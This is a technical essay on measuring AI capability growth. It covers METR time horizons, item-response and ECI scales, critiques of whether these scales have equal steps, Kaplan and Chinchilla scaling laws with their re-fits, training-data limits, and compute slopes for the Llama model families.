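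P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and h and β are fitted for each model. When t equals h, the formula gives 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The slope β measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. For any other success rate p, the horizon is h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β). A model with a 50% horizon of two hours and a slope of 1 has an 80% horizon of 30 minutes. If its slope were 0.5, its 80% horizon would be seven and a half minutes.

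A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models usually finish them much faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so a model's chance of success on a particular two-hour task can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks of about that length, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, and a person who knew the code would often be faster. A thousand one-hour problems still count as one-hour tasks, not as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do them separately.

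Fast progress has made the scale hard to maintain. The version METR released in January 2026 had 228 tasks, but only 31 of them took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the lengths of the other 26. In May 2026, METR estimated that an early Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had a horizon of at least 16 hours. The confidence interval ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, although no task in the set was longer than 30 hours. METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

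The curve also behaves oddly when a model is near the end of its range. In March 2026, METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours. Opus 4.6 had failed a few very short tasks, and when METR changed the data to count every task under 15 minutes as a success, the horizon fell to nine hours, even though the model's record was now strictly better. The failures had made the curve slope gently, and without them it fell more steeply and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the figure to about seven hours.

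Errors like these matter more for a single model's horizon than for the trend. In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with uncertainty in the human times included. A systematic error in those times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. This makes sense because multiplying every horizon by the same factor leaves the number of doublings between two models unchanged. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR's better workers had done the harder tasks, which could distort the trend itself.

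METR released a new set of tasks, including much longer ones, on November 20, 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the set. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons have been doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

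The update also found that models did worse on open-ended work. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A horizon of a working week therefore applies to tasks with checkable answers, mostly in software. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

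### One improvement on several scales

METR's formula is the item-response formula with log h in place of the ability C and log t in place of the difficulty D. METR measures the difficulty of each task by timing people on it where it can, while Ho and colleagues infer the difficulty of each test from the models' scores.

Elo's formula also has this shape. If β is 1, METR's formula simplifies to P(success) = h / (h + t), which is the Bradley–Terry formula with the model's horizon and the task's length as the two strengths. The table shows a hypothetical model with β = 1 as its horizon doubles four times. The last column treats a one-hour task as an opponent rated 1,500.

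| Time horizon | Success on one-hour tasks | Ability (natural log of hours) | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 0 | 1,500 |
| 2 hours | 67% | 0.69 | 1,620 |
| 4 hours | 80% | 1.39 | 1,741 |
| 8 hours | 89% | 2.08 | 1,861 |
| 16 hours | 94% | 2.77 | 1,982 |

Down the table, the horizon grows exponentially, the ability and the Elo rating rise linearly, and the percentage levels off. Someone who saw only one column might conclude that progress was accelerating, steady or nearly over, depending on the column.

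Ho and colleagues found much the same relation between their abilities and METR's horizons, though they had fitted the abilities without using METR's data. They worked out a formula from about 60% of the models that had both measurements and checked it on the rest:

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

The formula accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. The table compares the formula's results for six models with METR's measurements on its original tasks.

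| Model | Ability, C | Horizon from the formula | Horizon METR measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 4 minutes | 5 minutes |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 7 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 minutes | 56 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 | 43 minutes | 86 minutes |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 minutes | 94 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 minutes | 138 minutes |

The formula is off by a factor of two for Claude Opus 4, but it tracks the horizon's rise from a few minutes to a few hours. Each extra 0.19 units of ability doubles the horizon, and a whole unit multiplies it by 40, so linear growth in ability means exponential growth in the horizon. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained about 0.55 units a year, which multiplies the horizon by 7.6 each year.

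Under this mapping, logarithmic returns to compute also become power-law returns. If each tenfold increase in compute adds b units of ability, it multiplies the horizon by e^(3.69 × b), so the scaling exponent is about 1.6 × b. For example, if b were 0.5, the exponent would be 0.8, and ten times the compute would give a horizon 6.3 times as long.

The scales do not match exactly even on METR's own tasks. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) estimated from the data how a task's difficulty for AI depends on how long it takes a human, whereas METR assumes a straight line on a logarithmic axis. They found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long were all about equally hard for AI. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

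They then rescaled and shifted the models' item-response abilities and plotted them next to METR's published horizons on a logarithmic axis. The two were almost identical, and closer to each other than METR's horizons were to Nguyen and Fithian's own improved estimates. METR's chart may therefore measure general ability on its tasks better than it measures literal task length. Nguyen and Fithian also warn that the relation between human time and difficulty could flatten or steepen again for tasks longer than a day. Forecasts of horizons measured in years rely on the relation not changing in either way.

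The mapping works even less well outside METR's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons inferred from ECI scores with what OpenAI and Google reported for AI work inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of this gap probably comes from comparing tidy test problems with messy projects, so it is weak evidence about which scale is better. But it does show that an ECI score can't be read as a number of hours of ordinary work.

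### Lewis's argument that none of the scales has equal steps

On an interval scale, equal differences in the number mean equal differences in the thing measured. Celsius is an interval scale because going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase in temperature as going from 20 to 30. Lewis argues that no current measure of AI capability is an interval scale. If that is right, nobody can tell from the charts whether capability in general is growing linearly, exponentially or ever more slowly.

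A test score is linked to whatever the test measures, which is in turn linked to the ability people care about. Loose links are enough to rank models, but saying how much better one model is requires both links to be almost exact. If one person gets 6 out of 10 on a math test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at math, but it would be absurd to call that person 50% better. Both links are almost exact when a stopwatch is used to measure how fast someone runs. The second link is loose when the same time is used to judge soccer ability, because speed helps in soccer but running 10% faster doesn't make someone a 10% better player.

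In the ECI, the size of each step depends on the logistic curve, which Epoch AI chose by convention. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the scores equally well. Lewis considers this a minor problem, because switching between curves of this kind changes the details but not the overall picture. The larger problem is that the formula assumes every test has the same curve, only shifted and stretched. Without that assumption, the method can still rank models but cannot measure how far apart they are.

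This affects the dispute over whether AI progress sped up in 2024. Both the ECI and METR's time horizons appear to show that it did, and people have treated their agreement as confirmation. But that was also when developers introduced reasoning models and testers introduced many new tests of reasoning, math and coding. Lewis found that tests released since the start of 2024 have slopes about one and a half times as steep, on average, as older ones. Shifting the mix of tests toward the new models' strengths could make progress appear to speed up. METR's trend also bends at about the point where its very short software tasks give way to longer ones. Lewis acknowledges that the evidence is far from conclusive, since a real acceleration could produce the same patterns.

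Time horizons look like the best candidate for a real scale because they have a true zero and a meaningful unit, but Lewis objects that treating them as one leads to strange conclusions. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that update would have been a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

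Lewis suggests that the exponential comes from the human side of the measurement. As problems get harder, the time people need to solve them seems to grow exponentially. Recalling a multiplication fact takes a second, while a question from a doctoral exam might take an outsider weeks of study. Research on how long people take to answer test questions supports this, since the times usually vary by multiples. On METR's tasks, the horizon about doubles with each extra 6 percentage points. On this view, taking the logarithm of the horizon would bring it closer to true capability and turn the exponential into a fairly straight line.

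Lewis concedes that models can still be ranked, since GPT-5 is better than GPT-4 on any of these scales, and that people can compare the sizes of some differences without measuring them. Most people would agree that the United States is further from North Korea than from Iceland in how democratic it is, and similar judgments can rule out the least plausible scales for AI.

In games, the odds of winning may be all people want to know, and Elo ratings give these directly for any two chess players. The odds are harder to interpret when they stand for something broader. A program that beats another in 999 contests out of 1,000 has 999 times its strength in the Bradley–Terry sense, but it might win that often by making only slightly fewer mistakes.

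Human task time is also meaningful in itself, because employers pay for work by the hour. Lewis accepts that a model able to do tasks twice as long might reasonably count as twice as productive, but finds the link to actual productivity loose. Horizons rose from about one hour to about five during 2025 and early 2026. Over roughly the same period, the effect of AI on programmers in METR's studies went from a slowdown of about 20% to a speedup of about 20%, with many caveats. Task time also depends on who does the work. METR's engineers completed some tasks from their own codebase about ten times faster than the people METR had hired to provide baseline times.

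Lewis's argument seems right about capability in general, and it affects prominent claims. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's November 2026 finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before is based on progress in ECI points. The finding is accurate on that scale, but the speedup would be larger on a scale that stretched the upper part of the ECI, and smaller or absent on one that compressed it.

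Some conclusions do not depend on the scale having equal steps. A developer needs the same amount of compute to match a given model, or to reach a given success rate on a given task, on any scale that keeps models in the right order. A limit on compute would also still imply a best achievable model. But the scale affects how large the gap between that model and today's looks, and whether the returns to compute count as logarithmic.

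### Matching the scale to the question

A good rule is to choose a scale whose unit fits the question, such as odds for a question about winning or hours for a question about finishing jobs.

| Question | Scale to use | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two models is better at this? | Any of them, or a percentage well away from 0 and 100 | Gives the order only |
| How often would one beat the other? | Elo rating | Applies to that game or contest |
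| How do models from different years compare, if they took different tests? | Item-response score or ECI | The size of the gaps depends on the tests and the assumed curve |
| How long a task can a model finish? | Time horizon | Covers mostly software tasks, and needs some tasks longer than the horizon |
| What is an improvement worth? | Money | Prices and adoption also depend on much besides ability |

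Forecasts across many orders of magnitude of compute are easier to make in Elo points, item-response scores or doublings of the time horizon, because past trends on these scales are closer to straight lines. The forecaster should then convert the final figure back into odds or hours. Ten more doublings would turn a horizon of one working week into one of about 20 working years, though they may look like a small addition to a chart.

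## Reading the loss curves of language models

Developers follow loss more closely than any score of ability because it falls very smoothly as compute grows and they can measure it throughout training. A language model reads text one token at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on a token is −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The model's overall loss is the average over many tokens, measured in nats. A loss of 3 nats corresponds to a typical probability of e^−3, or 5%, for the right token. At 2 nats the probability is 14%, and at 1 nat it is 37%.

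Two losses are comparable only if they are measured on the same text, split into tokens the same way. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so switching to a tokenizer with longer tokens can raise the loss without making the model worse.

### Kaplan's straight line

The best-known loss curve comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. When they divided compute in the best way between model size and data, the loss L followed a power law over eight orders of magnitude:

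L = (C_c / C)^0.050

C is training compute, and C_c is a constant of about 2.7 × 10^28 operations. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, so halving the loss takes about a million times the compute.

This formula sets no lower limit on the loss, so with enough compute the loss would approach zero and a model could predict every word of an unfamiliar book. Kaplan and colleagues pointed out that the trend had to level off before then. They also found that it conflicted with another of their results. Their recipe spent most new compute on larger models, so the training text grew only as about C^0.26. Past about 9 × 10^23 operations, a model trained on so little text could not reach the loss that the compute formula predicted. They estimated that the two results crossed at a loss of about 1.7 nats, and warned that the position of the crossing could be off by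 an order of magnitude either way.

GPT-4's training run used about 20 times the compute at which Kaplan and colleagues expected the formula to fail, and GPT-6 Astra's used about 1,000 times as much. At 10^27 operations the formula gives a loss of 1.18 nats, far below the loss at which they expected it to fail.

### Hoffmann's curve with a floor

A team at DeepMind added the floor two years later. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and fitted

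L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the irreducible loss. The next term is the penalty for having only N parameters, and the last is the penalty for training on only D tokens. Their sum is the reducible loss.

Training compute C is about 6 × N × D, so a developer with a fixed budget has to trade model size N against training data D. The loss is lowest when N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and D as C^(α/(α+β)). The penalties for limited size and limited data then both shrink as C^(−γ), where γ = αβ/(α+β). Since α and β are similar, with 100 times the compute the best model should be about ten times as large and trained on about ten times as much text. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most of the increase into size.

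To test this, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took as much compute as training DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on nearly every test.

The published constants were wrong, however. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 245 data points from a chart by reading the position and color of each dot, then repeated the fit without five outliers. The original constants fitted these data poorly and implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues had used 20 for Chinchilla. One of the original authors traced the problem to the fitting software, which had stopped before it reached the best values. The last four rows of the table are calculated from the constants above them.

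| | Original fit | Re-fit |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss, E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| Size penalty | 406.4 / N^0.339 | 482.0 / N^0.348 |
| Data penalty | 410.7 / D^0.285 | 2,085 / D^0.366 |
| Compute exponent, γ | 0.155 | 0.178 |
| Compute needed to halve the reducible loss | × 88 | × 49 |
| Reducible loss at 10^27 operations | 0.071 | 0.042 |
| Training tokens at 10^27 operations | 137 trillion | 50 trillion |

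For a developer who always chooses the best size and amount of data, the re-fit simplifies to

L = 1.817 + 0.042 × (C / 10^27)^−0.178

The reducible loss halves for every 1.7 orders of magnitude of compute, or 1.9 with the original constants.

### Why one curve needs a million and the other about fifty

On Kaplan's curve, halving the whole loss takes a million times the compute, while on the re-fitted curve, it takes about 50 times the compute to halve only the reducible loss, which is the part above the floor. The re-fitted curve gives a model trained with 10^27 operations a loss of 1.859 nats. A million times the compute would cut that model's reducible loss twelvefold but its total loss by only 2%, and no amount of compute could halve the total, because the floor makes up more than half of it.

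The two curves look much more alike at the scale of the early experiments. Around 10^20 operations, the re-fitted curve has a reducible loss of 0.74 nats and a total loss of 2.55 nats. Increasing compute tenfold from there lowers the total loss by about 10%, close to the 11% on Kaplan's curve. At 10^27 operations, a tenfold increase lowers the total loss on the re-fitted curve by less than 1%.

Fitting a straight line to data that are levelling off also gives too small an exponent. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) fitted the losses of six openly released models of different sizes with and without a floor. Leaving out the floor nearly halved the exponent and made the fit's squared error almost ten times as large. The paper concludes that a total loss with a floor should look curved on a log-log plot, and that a straight line is a warning sign.

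The disagreement over how to spend compute arose instead from how parameters were counted. Barkeshli and colleagues reproduced both recommendations with the same small models. When they counted all the parameters, the recommended model size and amount of data grew about equally with compute, as Hoffmann and colleagues had found. Size grew much faster than data when they left out the parameters that store the vocabulary, as Kaplan and colleagues had.

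### Five, ten and seventeen more orders of magnitude

The next table extends the re-fitted curve from GPT-6 Astra's 10^27 operations to roughly the limit set by a year of sunlight on Earth. It converts tokens to words at 1.4 tokens per word, the ratio in Kaplan's data.

| Training compute | Orders added | Reducible loss | Total loss | Words of training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 0 | 0.042 | 1.859 | 3.6 × 10^13 |
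| 10^32 | 5 | 0.0053 | 1.823 | 9.8 × 10^15 |
| 10^37 | 10 | 0.0007 | 1.818 | 2.7 × 10^18 |
| 10^44 | 17 | 0.00004 | 1.817 | 6.9 × 10^21 |

Five more orders of magnitude of compute would remove 87% of the remaining reducible loss, and ten would remove 98%. The typical probability of the right token would rise from 15.6% to a limit of 16.2%. By that measure, the returns to compute are nearly exhausted. But seventeen more orders of magnitude would halve the reducible loss ten times, once every 1.7 orders, and a developer who cares about the remaining mistakes could reasonably measure returns by these halvings.

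How much further the loss can fall is very uncertain. Besiroglu and colleagues report a standard error of 0.03 nats for their floor, not much less than the whole reducible loss at 10^27 operations. The original fit predicts a total loss of 1.764 nats at that scale, which is below the re-fit's floor. The experiments behind both fits also used over four orders of magnitude less compute than 10^27 operations, so even the first row of the table is an extrapolation.

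### Where the text would come from

To follow the curve, a training run the size of GPT-6 Astra's would need 36 trillion words of text. In a comment on Econlib's *the importance of diminishing returns*, Gwern Branwen, who runs Gwern.net, put Google Books at a few hundred million books' worth of text and noted that published papers described training on only a few million books. At 100,000 words a book, 300 million books would hold 30 trillion words, roughly enough for one such run. Newspaper archives, social media and users' own conversations would add to this.

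They could not supply enough text for the later rows of the table. If eight billion people each speak 16,000 words a day, humanity speaks about 5 × 10^16 words a year. A run of 10^32 operations would need about two and a half months of everything everyone says, a run of 10^37 nearly 60 years, and a run of 10^44 about 150,000 years. Branwen also suggested paying graduate students $20 for every thousand good words. At that price, the text for 10^32 operations would cost about $200 trillion, more than the world economy produces in a year.

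Developers sometimes train on even more text than the curve indicates. A smaller model trained for longer costs less to run, and FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, which describes a set of openly released models, says such a model may be the better choice for heavy use.

Repeating text could stretch the supply of training data. Hoffmann and colleagues never trained a model on the same text twice, so their curve does not show how much a second pass would lower the loss. Liu and Gore (2026) argue in *Neural Scaling Universality* that training is limited by the number of steps a model takes, and that reusing text could keep lowering the loss once the collection is large and varied enough. They infer this from their theory and do not test it. Developers can also train on AI-written text, but the fitted curve describes human text, so its constants may not apply.

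A shortage of text would stop progress along this curve well before a shortage of energy did. If D is fixed, the data penalty stays the same however large the model becomes. A developer limited to 50 trillion tokens would have a data penalty of 0.020 nats, which is about half the reducible loss at 10^27 operations, and more compute could remove only the other half.

### How far the fitted curves can be trusted

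Even with unlimited text, a wide range of curves fits the data from past runs. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) applied the usual fitting procedure to four published sets of training runs, then searched for other constants that matched each set at least as well. At 300 times the compute of the largest run, the predicted compute needed to reach a given loss differed between the fits by a factor of 14 in the best case and 146 in the worst.

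Better curve-fitting software would remove some of this spread, but not all. In an artificial example, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two curves that disagreed by a factor of 75 even though both had fitting errors within 1% of the best possible. A 300-fold extrapolation covers only two and a half orders of magnitude.

The formula itself may also be slightly wrong. It adds the penalties for size and data as if they were independent. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that increasing both together lowers the loss by more than the two separate gains combined. They raised the sum of the penalties to a fitted power:

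L = E + (A / N^α + B / D^β)^k

When k is 1, this is Hoffmann's formula. On Videau and colleagues' own training runs, the change cut the average error in predicting much larger runs from 5.2% to 0.7%. On runs from another team, the error only fell from 2.5% to 2.3%. A 2% error on 1.86 nats is 0.037 nats, almost as much as the entire reducible loss at 10^27 operations.

The two formulas also give different recommended ratios of tokens to parameters. Videau and colleagues report that the difference grows to a factor of 100 at the scale of leading models. For a fixed amount of compute, that changes the amount of text by a factor of ten, so the word counts in the table above could be wrong by at least that much.

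A single power law may not be enough either. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) models loss as a floor plus two power-law terms with different exponents. The term with the larger exponent shrinks faster, so at high compute most of the loss above the floor comes from the other term. If real curves have this shape, a single power law fitted to small runs will predict too low a loss for large ones.

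### Ord's paradox and Branwen's test

In *The Scaling Paradox*, an essay for Forethought, Ord argues that the usual charts hide how poor the returns are. Both axes of Kaplan's charts are logarithmic, and each is stretched to fill the frame. The line therefore runs from corner to corner, even though the compute axis covers many orders of magnitude and the loss axis covers only about half of one. If a tenfold change took up the same distance on both axes, the line would slope down at about three degrees.

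Ord also inverts the exponents for data and model size. If accuracy is defined as one divided by the loss, the data needed grows as about the 11th power of accuracy, and the number of parameters as the 13th. Ord considers Hoffmann's results even worse, because their line bends on a log-log chart and so they show weaker returns than a power law.

Ord is right about the charts, but the bend is weaker evidence, because a floor would produce it even if the reducible loss kept falling as a perfect power law. The 20th power in Ord's rule for compute also depends on measuring loss from zero. Kaplan and colleagues suggested imagining a version of the test text with random tokens added, which would raise every model's loss by the same constant without making any model worse. Halving the total loss would then be much harder, or impossible, but each model's distance from the floor would stay the same.

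Ord thinks the developers were enthusiastic because they could still spend much more. A big company could afford even a run thousands of times larger than any before it, and the possible benefits were large enough to justify the cost. Ord takes the curves as proof that scaling is "poor but predictable".

Branwen had answered a similar complaint two months before Ord's essay appeared. The economist Scott Sumner had written on Econlib that someone who had absorbed ten good economics textbooks would not know even twice as much after another hundred, and that language models probably faced the same problem. Sumner cited a Bloomberg report that an OpenAI model, known internally as Orion, had fallen short of expectations. Branwen replied that returns had diminished from the start, and that developers had measured the curves and used them to plan their models. As in *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*,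 Branwen's test was whether a model did worse than the known curve predicted.

By that standard, the reports about Orion were hard to interpret. Branwen listed several things that could have happened:

- The training run failed for technical reasons.
- The run was only about ten times larger than GPT-4's, so the gain was bound to be modest.
- The model predicted text as well as expected, but its test scores did not improve.
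- The test scores improved, but users did not find the model more useful.

Only a loss above the predicted one would show that the curve itself had failed.

Developers can make this test fair by publishing the prediction first. The Marin team, which trains open models, predicted a loss of 2.252 before starting a run of 10^23 operations (Liang, 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*). The finished model's loss was lower. One success at that scale is good evidence that developers can forecast their next run, but little evidence about runs many orders of magnitude larger.

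Ord and Branwen disagree mostly about which feature of the loss curve deserves attention, and a forecast that extends to physical limits must account for both. The forecast depends on the curve continuing to hold, and the curve's small exponent then determines how little each additional operation lowers the loss.

### What a small change in loss can hide

Loss is an average over every token, and most tokens have little to do with difficult reasoning. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on getting a step of an argument right, such as the final number in a calculation. If a better model raises the probability of the correct token in those places from 1% to 90%, its loss on each falls by ln(90), or 4.5 nats, but its average loss falls by only 0.0045 nats. An unnoticeable improvement could lower the average just as much, if the model raised the probability of every correct token, including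 commas and words in common phrases, by a relative 0.45%.

So we cannot tell from a fall in loss alone whether a model has learned to calculate or has become slightly better at punctuation. At 10^27 operations, 0.0045 nats is about a tenth of the reducible loss on the re-fitted curve. That reducible loss could therefore come from several missing abilities as important as the one in the example, or mostly from rare names and obscure facts.

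Two models can have similar predicted losses but quite different benchmark scores, as Chinchilla and Gopher do. With the re-fitted constants, Chinchilla's predicted loss is 1.974 nats and Gopher's is 2.000, a difference of 1.3%. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. The comparison is imperfect because Hoffmann and colleagues also changed the tokenizer, the mix of training text and the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters).

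Kaplan and colleagues expected something like this. They compared loss to the size of an economy, which grows smoothly while the technologies behind the growth arrive one at a time. But the comparison does not guarantee that every small drop in loss comes from a new ability.

### Why the curve is a power law

The most common explanation for power-law loss curves is that the training text itself contains power laws. Language has a few very common patterns and many rare ones, and learning a rarer pattern lowers the loss by less. Suppose a model learns patterns in order of importance, and the k-th pattern lowers the loss by an amount proportional to k^−(1+a). After the model has learned n patterns, the loss it could still remove is the sum of all the later terms, which is roughly proportional to n^−a. If n grows in proportion to the model's size, this remaining loss is a power law in size.

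IAIFI describes a more mathematical version. Researchers can break the variation in a data set into independent directions and rank them by size. In many data sets, the sizes fall as a power law. A larger model trained on more data captures more of these directions. Its remaining error comes from the directions it has missed, so the error also follows a power law.

Another account uses geometry. If the data lie on a smooth surface with d dimensions, a model can lower its error by dividing the surface into smaller regions. Halving the width of the regions requires 2^d times as many regions. That is about 1,000 times as many with 10 dimensions and about a million with 20, so data with many independent features would produce very small exponents. Barkeshli and colleagues doubt that this applies to their own experiments, because sequences of separate tokens don't obviously lie on a smooth surface.

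Those experiments also count against the idea that the data must contain a power law for the loss to follow one. Barkeshli and colleagues generated sequences from random walks on a network of about 8,000 points with randomly placed links. Neither the network nor the sequences contained a power law. When small language models were trained to predict the next point, a power law still fitted their losses much better than an exponential curve did.

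Liu and Gore trace the exponents to the design of the models instead. The last step in a language model, called softmax, turns scores into probabilities. As the probabilities approach the right answer, the signal for further learning fades. Liu and Gore calculate that this makes the loss fall in inverse proportion to the cube root of training time. A model must also fit more concepts than it has dimensions to store them in, which causes an error inversely proportional to its width. Its layers reduce errors by averaging, which leaves a second error inversely proportional to its depth.

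The number of parameters grows as width squared times depth, so for a model of the best shape the two errors together shrink as N^(−1/3). When a model sees each text once, the amount of data measures training time, so the data penalty shrinks as D^(−1/3). Since N and D each grow as the square root of compute, the reducible loss falls as C^(−1/6). This exponent, about 0.167, lies between the two fits of Hoffmann's data and means that halving the reducible loss takes 2^6 = 64 times the compute.

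The accounts have different implications for the next seventeen orders of magnitude. If Liu and Gore are right, better data and modest design changes can lower the whole curve, but only a quite different kind of model would make it steeper. If the exponent comes from the data, a developer might improve it by choosing different text. Barkeshli and colleagues found some support for this. The exponent for model size was about 0.98 when their models learned a simplified language in which each token depended only on the one before, and about 0.5 for more realistic artificial text. But they used very small models, and the exponent for data changed much less.

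The power law could also end. *From Spectra to Joint Schedules in LLM Pre-training* (2026) points out that an apparent power law may stop once a model has used up a finite supply of slowly learned patterns. Beyond that point, the loss could approach its floor faster than any power law, and further compute would then barely reduce it. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) concludes that the basic reason for the power law remains unclear. Until researchers find that reason, a forecast over seventeen orders of magnitude has to assume that a pattern seen in much smaller runs continues, with no theory to predict where it should stop.

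## Measuring how ability scores rise with training compute

A loss curve shows how well models predict text, but not how much their abilities improve. To measure that directly, researchers need an ability score and a compute estimate for each of several models. Developers improved their methods and data over the same years in which they raised compute, so a line fitted through old and new models together would wrongly attribute the gains from better methods and data to compute.

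### Comparing models made the same way

Developers often release a family of models, which differ in size but share the same data and methods. Ho and colleagues use families to isolate the effect of compute. For each one they fit

ability = k × ln(F) + b

Ability is the score on their scale, which combines many benchmarks, and F is training compute in operations. The slope, k, is the return to compute. The constant b is higher for families made with better methods. If a new method cuts the compute needed by the same factor at every size, b rises and k stays the same. The procedure has four steps:

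1. Choose models from one family, leaving out any that learned from a larger model's answers.
2. Estimate the training compute of each model.
3. Fit a straight line to ability against the logarithm of compute.
4. Repeat this for other families and average the slopes.

Ho and colleagues had enough data for three model families, all from Meta, with four models each. Multiplying k by 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10, gives the gain from a tenfold increase in compute. The last column of the table shows how much extra compute it would take at each slope to cover the 1.05 units between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

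| Family | Slope, k | Ability gained per tenfold increase | Orders of magnitude from GPT-4 to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.41 | 2.5 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 3.8 |
| Average | 0.168 | 0.39 | 2.7 |

On the average slope, a developer using GPT-4's methods would have needed about 500 times GPT-4's compute to match GPT-5. Ho and colleagues estimate that GPT-5's training took about 10^26 operations, roughly a fifth of Grok 4's compute and only five times GPT-4's. A fivefold increase would raise the score by about 0.27 units, a quarter of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The rest presumably came from better methods and data, including training models to reason before answering.

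### The Llama models on Epoch AI's index

Anyone can repeat this exercise with published figures. Epoch AI lists ECI scores for individual models, with 90% confidence intervals, and Meta's papers give the size of each Llama model and the amount of text used to train it. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that every model in that family was trained on 2 trillion tokens. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives about 15 trillion for Llama 3.1, and 15.6 trillion for its largest model.

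Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. For the largest Llama 2 model, that is 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion, or 8.4 × 10^23 operations. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25, the same figure Meta reports.

| Model (parameters) | Training compute | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 8.4 × 10^22 | 98.4 | 89.3 to 105.2 |
| Llama 2 (13 billion) | 1.6 × 10^23 | 105.6 | 97.5 to 110.8 |
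| Llama 2 (34 billion) | 4.1 × 10^23 | 104.6 | 96.0 to 110.3 |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 8.4 × 10^23 | 113.6 | 106.0 to 117.5 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 7.2 × 10^23 | 115.4 | 104.2 to 121.4 |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion) | 6.3 × 10^24 | 125.5 | 120.1 to 127.3 |
| Llama 3.1 (405 billion) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 129.0 | 124.7 to 130.8 |

The best straight line through the Llama 2 models rises 12.6 points for each tenfold increase in compute. The line for the original LLaMA family rises 12.4 points, and the family's four models lie almost exactly on it.

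Across the Llama 3.1 models, scores rise 8.0 points per tenfold increase in training compute, but the rate falls as the models get larger. The 70-billion-parameter model used 8.8 times the compute of the 8-billion model and scored 10.1 points higher, a rate of 10.8 points per tenfold increase. The 405-billion model used 6 times the compute of the 70-billion model and scored only 3.5 points higher, a rate of 4.5.

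These slopes are broadly in line with those of Ho and colleagues. One unit on their scale is worth about 24 ECI points, based on the scores of GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on both scales, so their average slope is about 9 ECI points per tenfold increase in compute. Forecasts depend heavily on which slope is used. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 23.8 ECI points apart, and closing that gap through compute alone would take 1.9 orders of magnitude more compute at the Llama 2 slope, 3.0 at the Llama 3.1 slope, and 5.3 at the slope of Llama 3.1's last step.

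### Why the largest Llama model gained so little

One possible cause is the amount of training text. Meta trained all three Llama 3.1 models on about the same amount, so nearly all the extra compute went into making the models larger, which helps less and less without more text.

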